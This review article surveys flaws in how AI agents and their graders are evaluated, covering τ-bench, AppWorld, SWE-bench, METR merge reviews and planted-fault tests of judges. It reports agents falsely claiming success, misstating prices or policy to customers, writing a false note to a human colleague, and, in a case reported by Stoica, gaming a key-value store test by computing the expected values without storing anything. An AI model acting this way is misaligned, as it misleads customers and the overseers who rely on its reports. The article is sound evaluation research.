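Five judges read 295 runs, using several different prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the best result, 0.64, when the agent's closing message was removed. It got 0.63 when given the full task specification, including the expected actions. Among failed runs, the judges rated those with confident endings as much more complete than those in which the agent admitted failure.

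GPT-5.6 Sol would probably do better. When a judge gives only a yes-or-no verdict, its AUROC is the average of the share of successes it passes and the share of failures it rejects. On Im's labelled runs, that average is about 0.73 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.52 for the main judge. Those runs include failures of every kind, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that judges can score above 0.65.

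Advani's alternative was a simple text classifier. It counts words and two-word phrases, gives more weight to distinctive ones, and learns from labelled runs which of them are associated with false success. On tasks absent from its training data, it reached an AUROC of 0.83. It took about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for a judge.

The gap between 0.83 and 0.64 overstates how much better the classifier recognises false success. Only 15 of the 616 false successes came from telecom, but 44% of the successful runs did. Classifying runs only by whether they came from telecom would score about 0.71 on the whole collection. The judges could not benefit from this difference, because Advani balanced their runs across domains. When trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, the classifier scored only 0.66 to 0.70.

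The labels are another concern, because they come from the same text that the classifier reads. By definition, every false success contains a phrase such as "has been" or "successfully", and these phrases are also the classifier's most important features. Successful runs don't always contain them, since the correct ending may be a refusal. If a share *q* of successful runs match the pattern used to label false successes, a program that only checked for that pattern would have an AUROC of 1 − *q*/2, or 0.83 when *q* is about a third.

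Advani tried to rule this out. Hiding the 30 most important words and phrases changed the AUROC by only 0.001, and a classifier that wasn't given the closing message still reached 0.92. This shows that other parts of the text carry information too. But the first test let the same tasks appear in both training and testing, and the second result is about as high as results from tests that also allowed this overlap. When tasks overlap, a classifier can do well by recognising the ones that agents often fail.

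The paper's most practical claim is that the classifier finds 4 to 8 times as many false successes as the best judge for the same amount of human review. When each flagged 10% of runs, the classifier found 72% of the false successes with 50% precision, and the judge found 13% with 58% precision. These figures show that the two were tested on collections with very different shares of false successes. That share equals precision × share flagged / share found, which gives 7% for the classifier's runs and 45% for the judge's. With 10 flags for every 45 false successes, the judge could have found at most 22% of them, whereas the classifier had enough flags to find them all.

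A company could still use such a classifier to decide which runs to review first. With 100 labelled examples of each kind from a new domain, a simple version's score in that domain rose from 0.69 to 0.83. But about 10% of the airline and retail runs were false successes, so finding 100 false successes at that rate would mean checking about 1,000 runs against the database.

### Claims that do not depend on wording

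AppWorld avoids the problem with the labels. When an agent finishes a task, it can record "success" or "fail" in a status field, so nobody has to interpret a closing message. Advani used published runs by four older models: GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder. Two of the four agent designs recorded "success" whenever they finished, so the analysis covers only the other two.

Of the failed runs with a recorded status, these agents reported "success" in 1,425 and "fail" in 454, so 75.8% were false successes. They reported "success" in 2,014 runs altogether, so about 71% of their success reports were wrong. This is good evidence that false success is not just an artefact of certain phrases. The 71% is weak evidence about current agents, because all four models are at least two generations old.

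The AppWorld test of graders is much less convincing. The judges, which read only the list of calls to the apps, scored at most 0.54, while the classifier scored 0.95. But every run in the set had failed, and Advani asked the graders to separate agents that falsely claimed success from agents that admitted failure. A judge that correctly answered "no" to "did the agent complete its task?" every time, with equal confidence, would score 0.5. The classifier learned which failed agents admit failure, which doesn't help a company find the failures among its finished runs.

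### Correct databases and broken rules

A database can also match the reference state after an agent has misled the customer or broken a rule. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call such a run a corrupt success. They ran three agents on the original τ-bench and had GPT-5 judge the transcripts, with the policy and the task's reference information in front of it. The judge checked six conditions:

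- the agent's actions complied with the policy;
- its statements about the policy were true;
- it did what it claimed to have done;
- it reported data correctly;
- it followed the customer's stated wishes;
- it answered the customer's questions.

A run kept its success only if it met all six. The table gives success rates before and after this test.

| Agent's model | Retail, benchmark score | Retail, all conditions met | Airline, benchmark score | Airline, all conditions met |
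|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes failed at least one condition. In retail, Mistral Large 3 fell from second place to last.

The agent took forbidden actions in only a minority of these runs. In the airline domain, the judge flagged 131 successes, and in 50 of them the agent's actions broke policy, counting improper offers and unnecessary transfers to a human. These 50 runs make up about 11% of GPT-5's airline successes, 15% of Kimi's and 29% of Mistral's. Kimi and Mistral misstated the policy at least as often as they took forbidden actions.

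Some of the misstatements would have made customers lose money or time. Mistral told a customer an upgrade would cost $69, the customer agreed, and the agent charged $209 to his gift card. The benchmark passed the run because the upgrade was in the database as expected. Kimi booked the right flight but told the passenger it left at 5 p.m. instead of 11 p.m.

Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 flagged airline runs themselves and confirmed 124. This supports the judge's flags, although the reviewers started with runs it had already flagged and didn't do the same for the successes it had cleared. The judge received more than Im's did, including the reference information, and it answered narrower questions.

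A few of the cases are faults in the benchmark. In one, GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel or change a ticket and offered a new booking for $186, which the airline's policy allows. The simulated customer said yes and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no turn to make the booking. The benchmark passed the run because the database had not changed. If GPT-5 had made the booking, it would have failed, because the reference state allowed no changes. Im's annotators found a similar problem in seven runs where the customer confirmed a change and left before the agent acted, and they counted the missing change against the agent.

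### Checks that agents skip

*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) looks for a narrower case, in which an agent makes a permitted change without first checking that it is permitted. Suppose a customer says "I booked this morning" and asks to cancel under the 24-hour rule. If the customer is telling the truth and the agent cancels without looking up the booking date, the database still ends up correct.

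The method first turns the policy into code that decides whether each change is allowed. For every change an agent made, the program replays this code and records which facts the code looks up. It then searches the earlier part of the run for a call to the same tool, or an equivalent one, that returned those facts. If there was none, the agent acted without the information it needed. The best version made no errors on about 400 runs that one of the researchers had labelled by hand. When a different model wrote the search code, most of the alarms were false.

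Across six agents on a corrected version of the airline tasks, 8% to 17% of runs that changed the database ended in the correct state but skipped a check. Im describes these figures as shares of state-changing calls, but they are shares of runs. Dividing by all successful runs instead gives roughly 7% to 16%, which is a better comparison with the results from Cao and colleagues.

The step agents skipped most often was checking a flight's status before moving a passenger onto it. Rabinovich and colleagues added a tool for looking up flight status directly, which the benchmark had lacked, but agents could also learn from a flight search that a flight was available. The rate therefore depends partly on what the researchers counted as an adequate check. The researchers also left out rules about asking the customer for confirmation, so the count misses some skipped steps.

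### Whether such runs should count as successes

The best reason to fail a run that skipped a check is that its result was correct only because the customer told the truth. Rabinovich and colleagues describe a clinic's booking assistant that gives discounts to Gold members. When a patient mentions being a Gold member, almost every agent applies the discount without looking up the membership. Honest patients are charged correctly, but the agent would also give the discount to anyone who falsely claimed to be a member. If every patient in the test is honest, an agent that looks up the membership gets the same score as one that doesn't.

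Following the procedure can also improve results. Kang and colleagues added a second model that tracks the steps the policy requires and prompts the agent with the next one. The share of telecom tasks that a GPT-5.4 agent passed in all four attempts rose from 19% to 61%. In retail, where few rules prescribe an order of steps, the share rose only from 60% to 61%.

One can argue instead for a harder test. If gullibility matters, the benchmark should include customers who lie, and the database will then show which agents believed them. This keeps the score tied to results and avoids asking a judge to interpret a rulebook, a task on which Im's two annotators had a kappa of only 0.31. Policies also contain many rules that can be broken without harming anyone. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes a run in which an agent correctly cancelled a customer's two duplicate flights.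 The paper's tool marked the agent down for remarks such as saying that the itinerary "now makes more sense", for writing to the customer in the same message as a tool call, and for not looking up the bookings again afterwards, a requirement taken from a plan the tool itself had predicted. Failing the run for any of this would make the score less informative.

Tasks with lying customers don't solve the whole problem, though. In one τ-bench task, a regular customer falsely claims to be a Gold member and demands compensation. GPT-5 looked up her record, which listed her as "regular", and then transferred her to a human colleague with a note calling her a Gold member. The database was unchanged, so the run passed. Comparing databases can't reveal the false note, even though the colleague might well have paid her because of it.

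The $209 upgrade should count as a failure on either view because the result was bad for the customer, who had agreed to pay $69. So should the wrong departure time. A skipped check followed by a correct change is a weaker reason to fail the run, since this customer got what they were entitled to. It is still evidence of how the agent will treat the next customer, so a benchmark would do better to report it as a separate rate than to ignore it or include it in the success score.

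## Software tests compared with reviewers

SWE-bench's hidden tests check the final state of the repository after a coding agent has changed it. They run the code on only a few inputs, so they don't show whether it works on others or whether it would be possible to maintain. A project's maintainers usually read a proposed change as well as test it, so their decisions about whether to accept it are a useful check on the test results.

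### A wrong patch that passes and a correct patch that fails

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a task from seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts. The task was to make a curve-fitting function handle missing data, but the benchmark's test used only a dataset in which both the *x* and the *y* values had gaps. An agent from IBM wrote code that deletes the missing values from each column separately and stops with an error if the columns then differ in length. The code passed the test, but if only *x* has a gap, the user gets an error instead of a curve.

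Someone reading the patch could spot a worse fault. If the third *x* and the fifth *y* are missing, each column loses one value, so the lengths still match. The function then pairs the fourth *x* with the third *y*, and the user gets a wrong curve with no warning.

Tests can also reject a correct solution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from Pylint, a tool for checking Python code that can also draw diagrams of a program. One issue was a request for these diagrams to show the data types that programmers declare. The developers' fix included a new function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name, although the issue never mentions it. If an agent solves the problem correctly but gives its function another name, the tests stop with an import error before they check any diagrams, even though a reviewer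 would have no reason to reject the patch.

Both errors occur because the developers wrote these tests to confirm a fix they already had, while the benchmark uses them to grade fixes the developers never saw.

### Rechecking patches that had passed

Researchers have looked for undeserved passes on SWE-bench since 2024. For *SWE-Bench+* (2024), Aleithan, Xue and colleagues read all 251 of one GPT-4 agent's patches that passed every test, according to the logs. They considered 78 (31%) suspicious because the fix was wrong or incomplete, or changed different files or functions from the developers' fix. The last group has only nine patches, but it shows a weakness of judging by reading alone, since a bug can often be fixed in more than one place. In another 82 cases, the issue or its comments contained the solution. That makes the task too easy, but it isn't a grading error, because a copied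 fix still works.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, tested 877 passing patches by three agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that human engineers had screened. The benchmark's grader ran only the test files that the developers had changed as part of their fix. When the researchers ran all the projects' test files, they found that 68 of the patches (7.8%) had broken something.

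They then had a model write tests that would pass with the agent's patch and fail with the developers' patch, or the reverse. The tests showed that 260 patches (29.6%) behaved differently from the developers' patches. A patch can behave differently and still be correct, so the researchers examined 77 of these by hand. They found 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51 because the intended behaviour was unclear from the issue. From the 22, they estimate that 11% of all passing patches were wrong and that this inflated the agents' scores by about 6 points. If the undecided patches were also wrong, the share would be about 31%.

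The gap between two of the agents also depends on how their patches are judged. LearnByInteract led OpenHands by 7.2 points in the official scores and by 6.4 points after the full set of developer tests. The lead shrinks to 2.2 points if every patch that behaved differently counts as a failure, a standard that is almost certainly too harsh.

*UTBoost* added tests written by GPT-4o, and two of the researchers reviewed each discrepancy. They found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with inadequate tests. On those tasks, 92 of 584 passing patches (15.7%) were wrong. On 23 such tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task version, 170 of 599 passing patches (28.4%) were wrong. These percentages apply only to the tasks with inadequate tests.

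The same study also found a fault in the program that reads the test log. The program sometimes read a line of description as the name of a test, so the grader could not determine whether the real test had passed. Correcting this overturned 79 passes on SWE-bench Verified, nearly as many as the new tests did. Together, the new tests and this correction removed 345 passes across Lite and Verified and changed 18 of 44 rankings on Lite and 11 of 45 on Verified. The two leading agents on Verified had scored 55.0% and 54.2%, but after the corrections they tied at 53.6%.

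The largest recheck is *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, March 2026), which used GPT-5 to write tests for lines of code that the original tests never reached. GPT-5 also wrote plausible but wrong patches, then added tests to reject any that still passed. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

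| Study | Passing patches checked | Method | Share found wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleithan and colleagues | 251, from one agent | Reading | 31.1% (suspicious) |
| Wang and colleagues | 877, from three agents | All developer tests | 7.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | The same 877 | New tests, then reading a sample | About 11% (estimated) |
| *UTBoost* | 584, on 26 weakly tested tasks | New tests | 15.7% |
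| *SWE-ABS* | 11,041, from 30 agents | New tests | 19.8% |

All these percentages are shares of passes. If the verdicts in *SWE-ABS* are correct and every patch the original tests rejected was really wrong, the original tests passed about 36% of the wrong patches, which is their false-positive rate.

The 19.8% share of rejected patches may be too high, because new tests can also be too strict. *SWE-ABS* inspected all 500 tasks and found that its tests for 53 of them enforced details of the developers' own patch. It corrected those tests, but excluding the 53 tasks instead lowers the share to 15.2%.

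Some of the remaining rejections are debatable too. In one Django task, agents had to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable. The developers' patch converts the password to text first. Patches from 25 agents do not, so they fail an added test that uses a number as the password. The paper's summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords, so calling these patches incorrect is a judgement about what Django ought to accept. Still, two of the researchers examined 100 rejected patches and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, so most of the rejections are probably deserved.

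Given these doubts about the tests, *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) treats their results as a reference standard rather than the truth when measuring how well language models judge patches.

### Where SWE-bench stands now

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove tasks with unfair tests. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and 500 were kept. In February 2026, the company reported a second audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they found.

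They judged 59.4% of the 138 tasks to be seriously flawed. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation, as in the Pylint task. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One of these tasks comes from a change to the mathematics library SymPy that fixed three issues. The agent receives a description of only one issue but has to pass the tests for all three.

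The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI picked, which a strong model often failed. It corresponds to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If nobody could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so the small remaining gap could reflect flaws in the tests more than limits of the models.

Models did pass some of the flawed tasks, however, by relying on memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't call for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of Django. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions from memory. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer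 set of longer tasks.

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation later in 2026. For *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, engineers and AI agents separately reviewed suspicious tasks among the 731 public ones in SWE-bench Pro. The engineers judged 34.1% of the 731 to be broken, compared with 27.4% in the agent-based review. Most of the defect categories cover tests that are too strict or descriptions that omit or misstate a requirement, but the engineers also found 9.4% of tasks with tests too weak to reject an incomplete fix. *SWE-ABS* had already found a similar weakness. Its added tests lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points on a sample of SWE-bench Pro, compared with 14.6 points on SWE-bench Verified.

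The best score on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, an agent that solved all the sound tasks and nothing else would score about 70%, so at least ten points of that score came from broken tasks. Tests that check too little can explain some of this, and so can copying. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from the projects' commit histories.

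On its page *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group Epoch AI now labels the older benchmark "Flawed". Neither benchmark is a good way to rank today's strongest models. But the audits remain relevant to any benchmark that reuses developers' tests, because the mismatch between those tests and other people's fixes will recur.

### What reviewers refuse

Reviewers can also reject a patch that works. METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, compared tests with reviewers in two studies.

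The first, METR's *Research Update* (2025), used 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests in 38% of its runs. METR then reviewed one run on each of 15 issues and judged that none of the changes, including the four that had passed the tests, could be accepted into its project without substantial further work.

Only one of those four patches failed to do what the issue asked. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three lacked proper documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and two had other quality problems, such as being verbose or hard to maintain. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make these patches acceptable. The 18 issues had taken the original developers an average of 1.3 hours, so even the refused patches could have saved time.

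One of the issues asked for a function that cuts up text without splitting an emoji in half. The agent's function behaved exactly like the developers' version, but METR rejected it because it repeated work that an existing function could do, added needless checks, and lacked tests and documentation. The run was a success for a benchmark of whether agents can write working code, though someone who had to accept the code into the project would reasonably disagree.

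Four passing patches are too few to estimate a rate, and the reviewers worked for METR and knew that an AI had written the code. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026) addressed both problems. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project, and merging it means accepting it. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, and they weren't told who had written any of the patches.

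For comparison, the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though the projects had merged all of them years earlier. Standards may have changed since then, and careful maintainers can disagree about style, so a refusal doesn't prove that a patch is bad.

Of the 296 AI patches, 265 had passed the tests. METR's unadjusted figures imply that the maintainers accepted about 37.4% of these. METR divides by the 68% to allow for refusals that even good patches receive:

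adjusted acceptance = 0.374 / 0.68 = 0.55.

By this estimate, a little under half of the passing patches would not be merged. The test-based success rate was 24 percentage points higher than the adjusted acceptance rate. The baseline is uncertain because it comes from 47 patches, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. Across that range, the share of passing patches that wouldn't be merged would be between 31% and 53%.

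The maintainers gave a main reason for each patch they refused: it didn't solve the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. Claude Opus 4 produced hardly any more acceptable patches than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its patches passed the tests and were refused only for poor quality. GPT-5 had more trouble with code quality than Anthropic's models did.

Maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being acceptable. They judged about 57% of the passing AI patches to be at least 80% of the way there, compared with 85% of the human ones. So some rejected patches needed only finishing touches, but roughly four in ten passing AI patches needed more.

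These patches were single attempts, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and revise the work. METR expects that better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers also had no tests to run, because the usual automatic checks no longer worked on the old versions of the projects, so when a maintainer wrote that a patch would not work, they were predicting this from reading the code.

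METR's maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid patches wrongly rejected on only one issue. This result isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 82 flawed tasks, because a flawed test doesn't always reject a valid patch. For example, a test may demand a function name that the task never mentions, but the patch it rejects may be wrong anyway. OpenAI also looked only at the hardest tasks. With only 27 issues in METR's sample, the true share of issues with wrongly rejected patches could also be as high as 18%.

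A merge decision depends both on whether the code does what the issue asked and on whether it has documentation and follows the project's style. These are better reported separately, because the first matters to anyone measuring an agent's ability to fix bugs, while the second matters mainly to someone estimating how much work the agent would save. The merge rate alone counts a correct function rejected for verbosity the same as one rejected for corrupting data.

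### What reading catches and what running shows

*One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) recounts a case that Ion Stoica, a computer scientist, described at a 2026 conference. A coding agent was asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The new version was about six times faster and passed its tests, but it no longer stored anything. The agent had noticed that the test data followed a pattern, so it wrote a program that calculated each expected value on request.

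The following invented example shows how this can work.

```
# The test
for i from 1 to 1000:  put("key" + i, "value" + i)
for i from 1 to 1000:  fail unless get("key" + i) is "value" + i

# A store that passes without storing anything
put(key, value):  do nothing
get(key):         return key with "key" replaced by "value"
```

Anyone who read the second half would see immediately that `put` does nothing, even if they hadn't anticipated the trick. A tester would have to anticipate it to write a test that catches it. Once someone knows about the trick, they can easily fix the test by having it save random values and read them back.

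Lorica separates two causes. The written requirements left out that the store must keep whatever a user gives it, and the test data was more regular than real data would be. Adding that requirement would not have changed the verdict, because the program would still have passed the same test on such regular data.

Reading a patch is less reliable when the patch depends on code elsewhere. In one SymPy task, the library failed to create ordinary points when a setting called `evaluate` was off, because it wrongly reported that their coordinates were imaginary. An agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever the setting was off, while the developers' patch fixed the check. Wang and colleagues could not tell from comparing the two patches whether the agent's was wrong, and had to look up how two other functions worked. A short test showed the error by trying to create a point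 with an imaginary coordinate, which the developers' version correctly rejected and the agent's version accepted.

In a Django task, an agent changed how the software encodes session data, the information it keeps about a visitor between pages. The patch passed the benchmark's tests, but another of the developers' tests, in a file the grader didn't run, showed that the existing decoding function couldn't handle the result. A reviewer looking only at the changed lines could easily miss this. Developers can also reuse a test to check the next agent's patch, while a reviewer has to start reading again.

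Running the code still doesn't show what it ought to do. One of the 51 patches that Wang and colleagues could not classify concerned Matplotlib, another charting library, which crashed when a user tried to save certain figures for later use. The agent's patch and the developers' patch both stopped the crash, but only the developers' patch kept a reloaded figure's link to its drawing surface. The issue didn't specify whether the link should survive. Running more tests would not have settled that, though one of Matplotlib's maintainers probably could have.

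## Graders tested with planted errors and empty work

The studies so far often left the right verdict in dispute, because experts disagreed or the task was ambiguous. Researchers can avoid such disputes, and the need to label anything, by deliberately adding errors to work they know is correct. If someone changes the total on a correct invoice from €480 to €840, a grader that passes the altered invoice has produced a false positive, and a grader that fails the original has produced a false negative.

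A planted error also shows what the grader reacted to, because the original and altered versions differ in only one place. Software engineers have checked their tests this way since the 1970s, a practice called mutation testing, and the deliberately wrong patches in *SWE-ABS* served the same purpose. But someone has to choose the errors, so the results show whether a grader can detect those errors, not how often agents make them or whether agents' own mistakes are harder to spot.

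### An agent that does nothing

The simplest failure to plant is empty work. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that returns only empty responses on the original τ-bench. This agent passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, where an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%.

An example in Zhu's talk on the paper *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* shows why. A customer asks to cancel a non-refundable ticket and get a refund. A good agent looks up the ticket and refuses, while the empty agent never replies to the customer. Both pass because they leave the database unchanged, which is the correct final state.

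The empty agent's passes also make other agents' scores hard to interpret. An agent that passes 25 of the 50 airline tasks could have passed anywhere from 6 (19%) to 25 (81%) of the 31 tasks that the empty agent fails, depending on how many of the other 19 it passed. Reporting the two groups separately would show where the agent falls in that range.

An empty agent can probably still pass some tasks in later versions of τ-bench. The communication check in τ²-bench, which *AppSci-Bench* (2026) reuses for its airline tasks, fails a silent agent only on tasks that list a fact to tell the customer. The original τ-bench also searched replies for required text, and the empty agent still passed 38% of the airline tasks. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) reports that the March 2026 release keeps the database and communication checks for the airline. For retail, the release adds statements about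 the conversation for a language model to verify, but only 40 of the 114 tasks contain any.

Other repairs mostly fix different faults, such as wrong answer keys. They include those by Sierra and Princeton HAL, and τ-Bench Verified, the corrected set used in *SABER* (2025). Even with a correct answer key, a grader can't tell an agent that refuses a request from one that says nothing if the key covers only the database.

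Requiring the agent to declare a refusal would help. OSWorld does this with its `FAIL` action for impossible tasks, although an agent that declared every task impossible would still pass 30 of 369, or 8%. Using a language model to grade the reply may not solve the problem either. Zhu and colleagues found that the model comparing answers on WebArena accepted an empty reply when the correct answer was "N/A".

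### A checklist for benchmark builders

Zhu and colleagues turned these and other faults into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Its first part, task validity, requires that an agent can succeed at a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. The second, outcome validity, requires that the grader passes a run if and only if the agent succeeded. The third covers how a benchmark reports its results and limitations. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular benchmarks and found that seven had faults in task validity, seven had faults in outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting.

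Several items bear directly on state checks:

- The check should accept every final state that a correct run could leave.
- It should cover parts of the environment that the agent ought to leave alone.
- The required change should be complex enough that a trivial or random one is unlikely to pass.
- An automatic solver should complete each task, to show that the task and its grader work.
- The benchmark should publish the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing.

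Refusal tasks can't meet the third condition, because the agent should leave the environment unchanged. Evidence that it refused has to come from its reply or its actions.

For software tests, the checklist also requires that the inputs affect the output. KernelBench, a benchmark for fast programs that run on graphics chips, tests them on random numbers. One task is to compute mean(softmax(*x*)). Softmax turns *n* numbers into *n* positive numbers that add up to 1, so their mean is always 1/*n*, whatever *x* is. A program that ignored its input and returned 1/*n* would therefore pass any number of random tests. After adding tests for cases that KernelBench had left out, such as unusual memory layouts, Zhu and colleagues estimated that it had overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

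### One wrong number in 38 documents

A check that rejects empty work may still pass a complete financial memo whose most important figure is wrong. Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Graders?*, tested for this at Scale AI, a company that builds training tasks for agents. They had coding models write 603 checking programs for office work such as spreadsheets and reports. Every program gave the reference answer full marks, but that doesn't show the programs could catch errors, because a program that passed everything would do the same.

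They then took the deliverables from 38 tasks and corrupted the most important number in each. None of the 38 programs failed the document, and 25 still gave it full marks. The other 13 detected the error but lowered the score by only 0.4% to 10.7%.

The drops were small because the programs averaged over many items. If item *i* has weight *w*ᵢ, and *c*ᵢ is 1 when the item is correct and 0 otherwise, then

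score = Σ *w*ᵢ*c*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ.

Here is an invented example for a memo about a company's profits:

| Item | Weight | Correct memo | Memo with wrong profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The net profit is right | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| The supporting figures are right | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| The charts are present | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| The sections and formatting are right | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Score | 20 | 20/20 = 1.00 | 18/20 = 0.90 |

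The second memo scores 90%, even though its net profit is wrong and a manager who relied on it could make a bad decision. Shi and colleagues recommend a hard condition for facts like this. Multiplying the score by *g*, which is 1 when the net profit is right and 0 when it is wrong, gives the second memo zero. A correct memo with one missing chart would still get partial credit.

A hard condition would fix only the 13 programs that had detected the error. The other 25 need a new item that tests the number. The condition also makes false negatives more damaging, because a program that rejects "$4.2m" when the answer key has "4,200,000" would reduce the whole score to zero. Such conditions therefore make sense only for the few facts that would make the document useless if wrong.

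Shi and colleagues make a related complaint about an *OSWorld 2.0* task in which the agent must read emails, find an approval letter among decoys and compile a checklist from ten files. A single comparison with a reference file decides the entire score. A leading model got 0 and two weaker models got 1, which Shi and colleagues call a ranking inversion. But the scores alone don't show that the grader was wrong, since the stronger model may have made a real mistake. Planting an error in a correct checklist, or rewording it without changing its meaning, would be a better test of the grader.

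The article also reports that the programs agreed with Scale's language-model judge on 99.5% of the items the judge passed. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because a program that passed everything would have scored 100%. The test with corrupted documents is more informative, although it covers only one kind of error and uses documents from the company's own collection. If the 38 programs are typical, the result is consistent with up to about 9% of such programs failing on a corrupted document. The article gives no results for repaired programs.

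Zhu et al. and Shi et al. also report that agents can exploit weak graders to earn high or even perfect scores without doing the work.

### Judges tested with one fault per run

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted faults in runs from a simulated refund support desk to test whether transcript judges would find them. A script first handles each request correctly. It verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks eligibility, then issues the refund or passes the case to a human, and replies.

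A program makes one change to the script's actions and replays them, so the tool results remain genuine. This produces 50 runs for each of six faults, to go with 100 clean runs. The refund tool works even if the agent hasn't checked eligibility, so some faulty runs still end with the correct refund.

Two judges used the same small open-weight model, Qwen2.5 14B. One read only the customer's request and the agent's reply, while the other read the whole run and had instructions to check each step. The last two columns show how often each judge flagged a run as faulty.

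| Planted fault | Outcome still correct | Reply changed | Reply only | Each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the refund policy | Yes | No | 34% | 100% |
| Looks up the policy for an invented product | Yes | No | 34% | 100% |
| Refunds the full price without checking eligibility | In half the runs | No | 74% | 100% |
| Refunds more than the authorised amount | No | No | 76% | 100% |
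| Stops before resolving the case | No | Yes | 100% | 96% |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | Yes | 50% | 18% |
| None (clean run) | Yes | No | 33% | 0% |

A judge that saw only the reply flagged 76% of the runs with excessive refunds, but it flagged the clean originals just as often. The planted fault didn't change the reply, so the judge read the same text in both cases and could not detect the fault.

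Mohammadi measures this with paired discrimination. Let *f* be 1 when the judge flags a run and 0 when it doesn't. For *n* faulty runs, each made from a clean original,

Δ = (1/*n*) · Σ [*f*(faulty runᵢ) − *f*(clean originalᵢ)].

Δ is the share of faulty runs that the judge flags minus the share of their clean originals that it flags. A perfect judge scores 1, while one that flags runs without regard to the fault scores 0, however many faulty runs it flags. For each of the four faults that left the reply unchanged, Δ was 0 for the reply-only judge and 1 for the judge that checked each step.

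The reply-only judge tended to flag runs that ended in a refund, whether or not anything was wrong. It flagged 23 of the 34 clean runs that correctly ended in a refund, but none of the 50 clean runs in which the purchase was too old, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. Mohammadi could plant the two refund faults only in runs where a refund was due, so this tendency made the judge appear to catch those faults more often.

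Recall was even more misleading for a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, which also had instructions to check each step. It caught 99% of the faults, but it flagged all 100 clean runs too.

The grader needed to read the steps, but its instructions also affected how many errors it caught. In a later experiment, Mohammadi showed the larger model every step and asked it only about the reply. It still caught all 100 faulty refunds, but only 32 of the 50 lookups for invented products and 6 of the 50 repeated order lookups.

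A check of the final outcome would have failed the 125 runs that ended wrongly and passed the other 175. The judge that checked each step flagged 77% of those 175, so it found many faults that an outcome check would have missed. A rule-based checker, which used the tool log but not the wording of the reply, caught four of the six kinds of fault without any false alarms, but missed the repeated lookup and the invented promise. A further rule requiring the script's exact order of steps caught every repeated lookup, but also rejected 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that the other rules had passed.

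### When a real agent makes the mistakes

The judge raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if only 5% of a company's runs were faulty, nearly half of the judge's flags could be wrong.

Mohammadi also had Qwen2.5 14B handle 60 requests itself. The rules flagged 13 of its runs, and in all 13 the agent had stopped early. The judge that checked each step flagged only 6 of those 13, although it had caught 44 of 50 planted early stops in the same round of tests. It also flagged 4 of the 47 runs the rules had passed. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13 early stops and 18 of the 47 runs the rules had passed.

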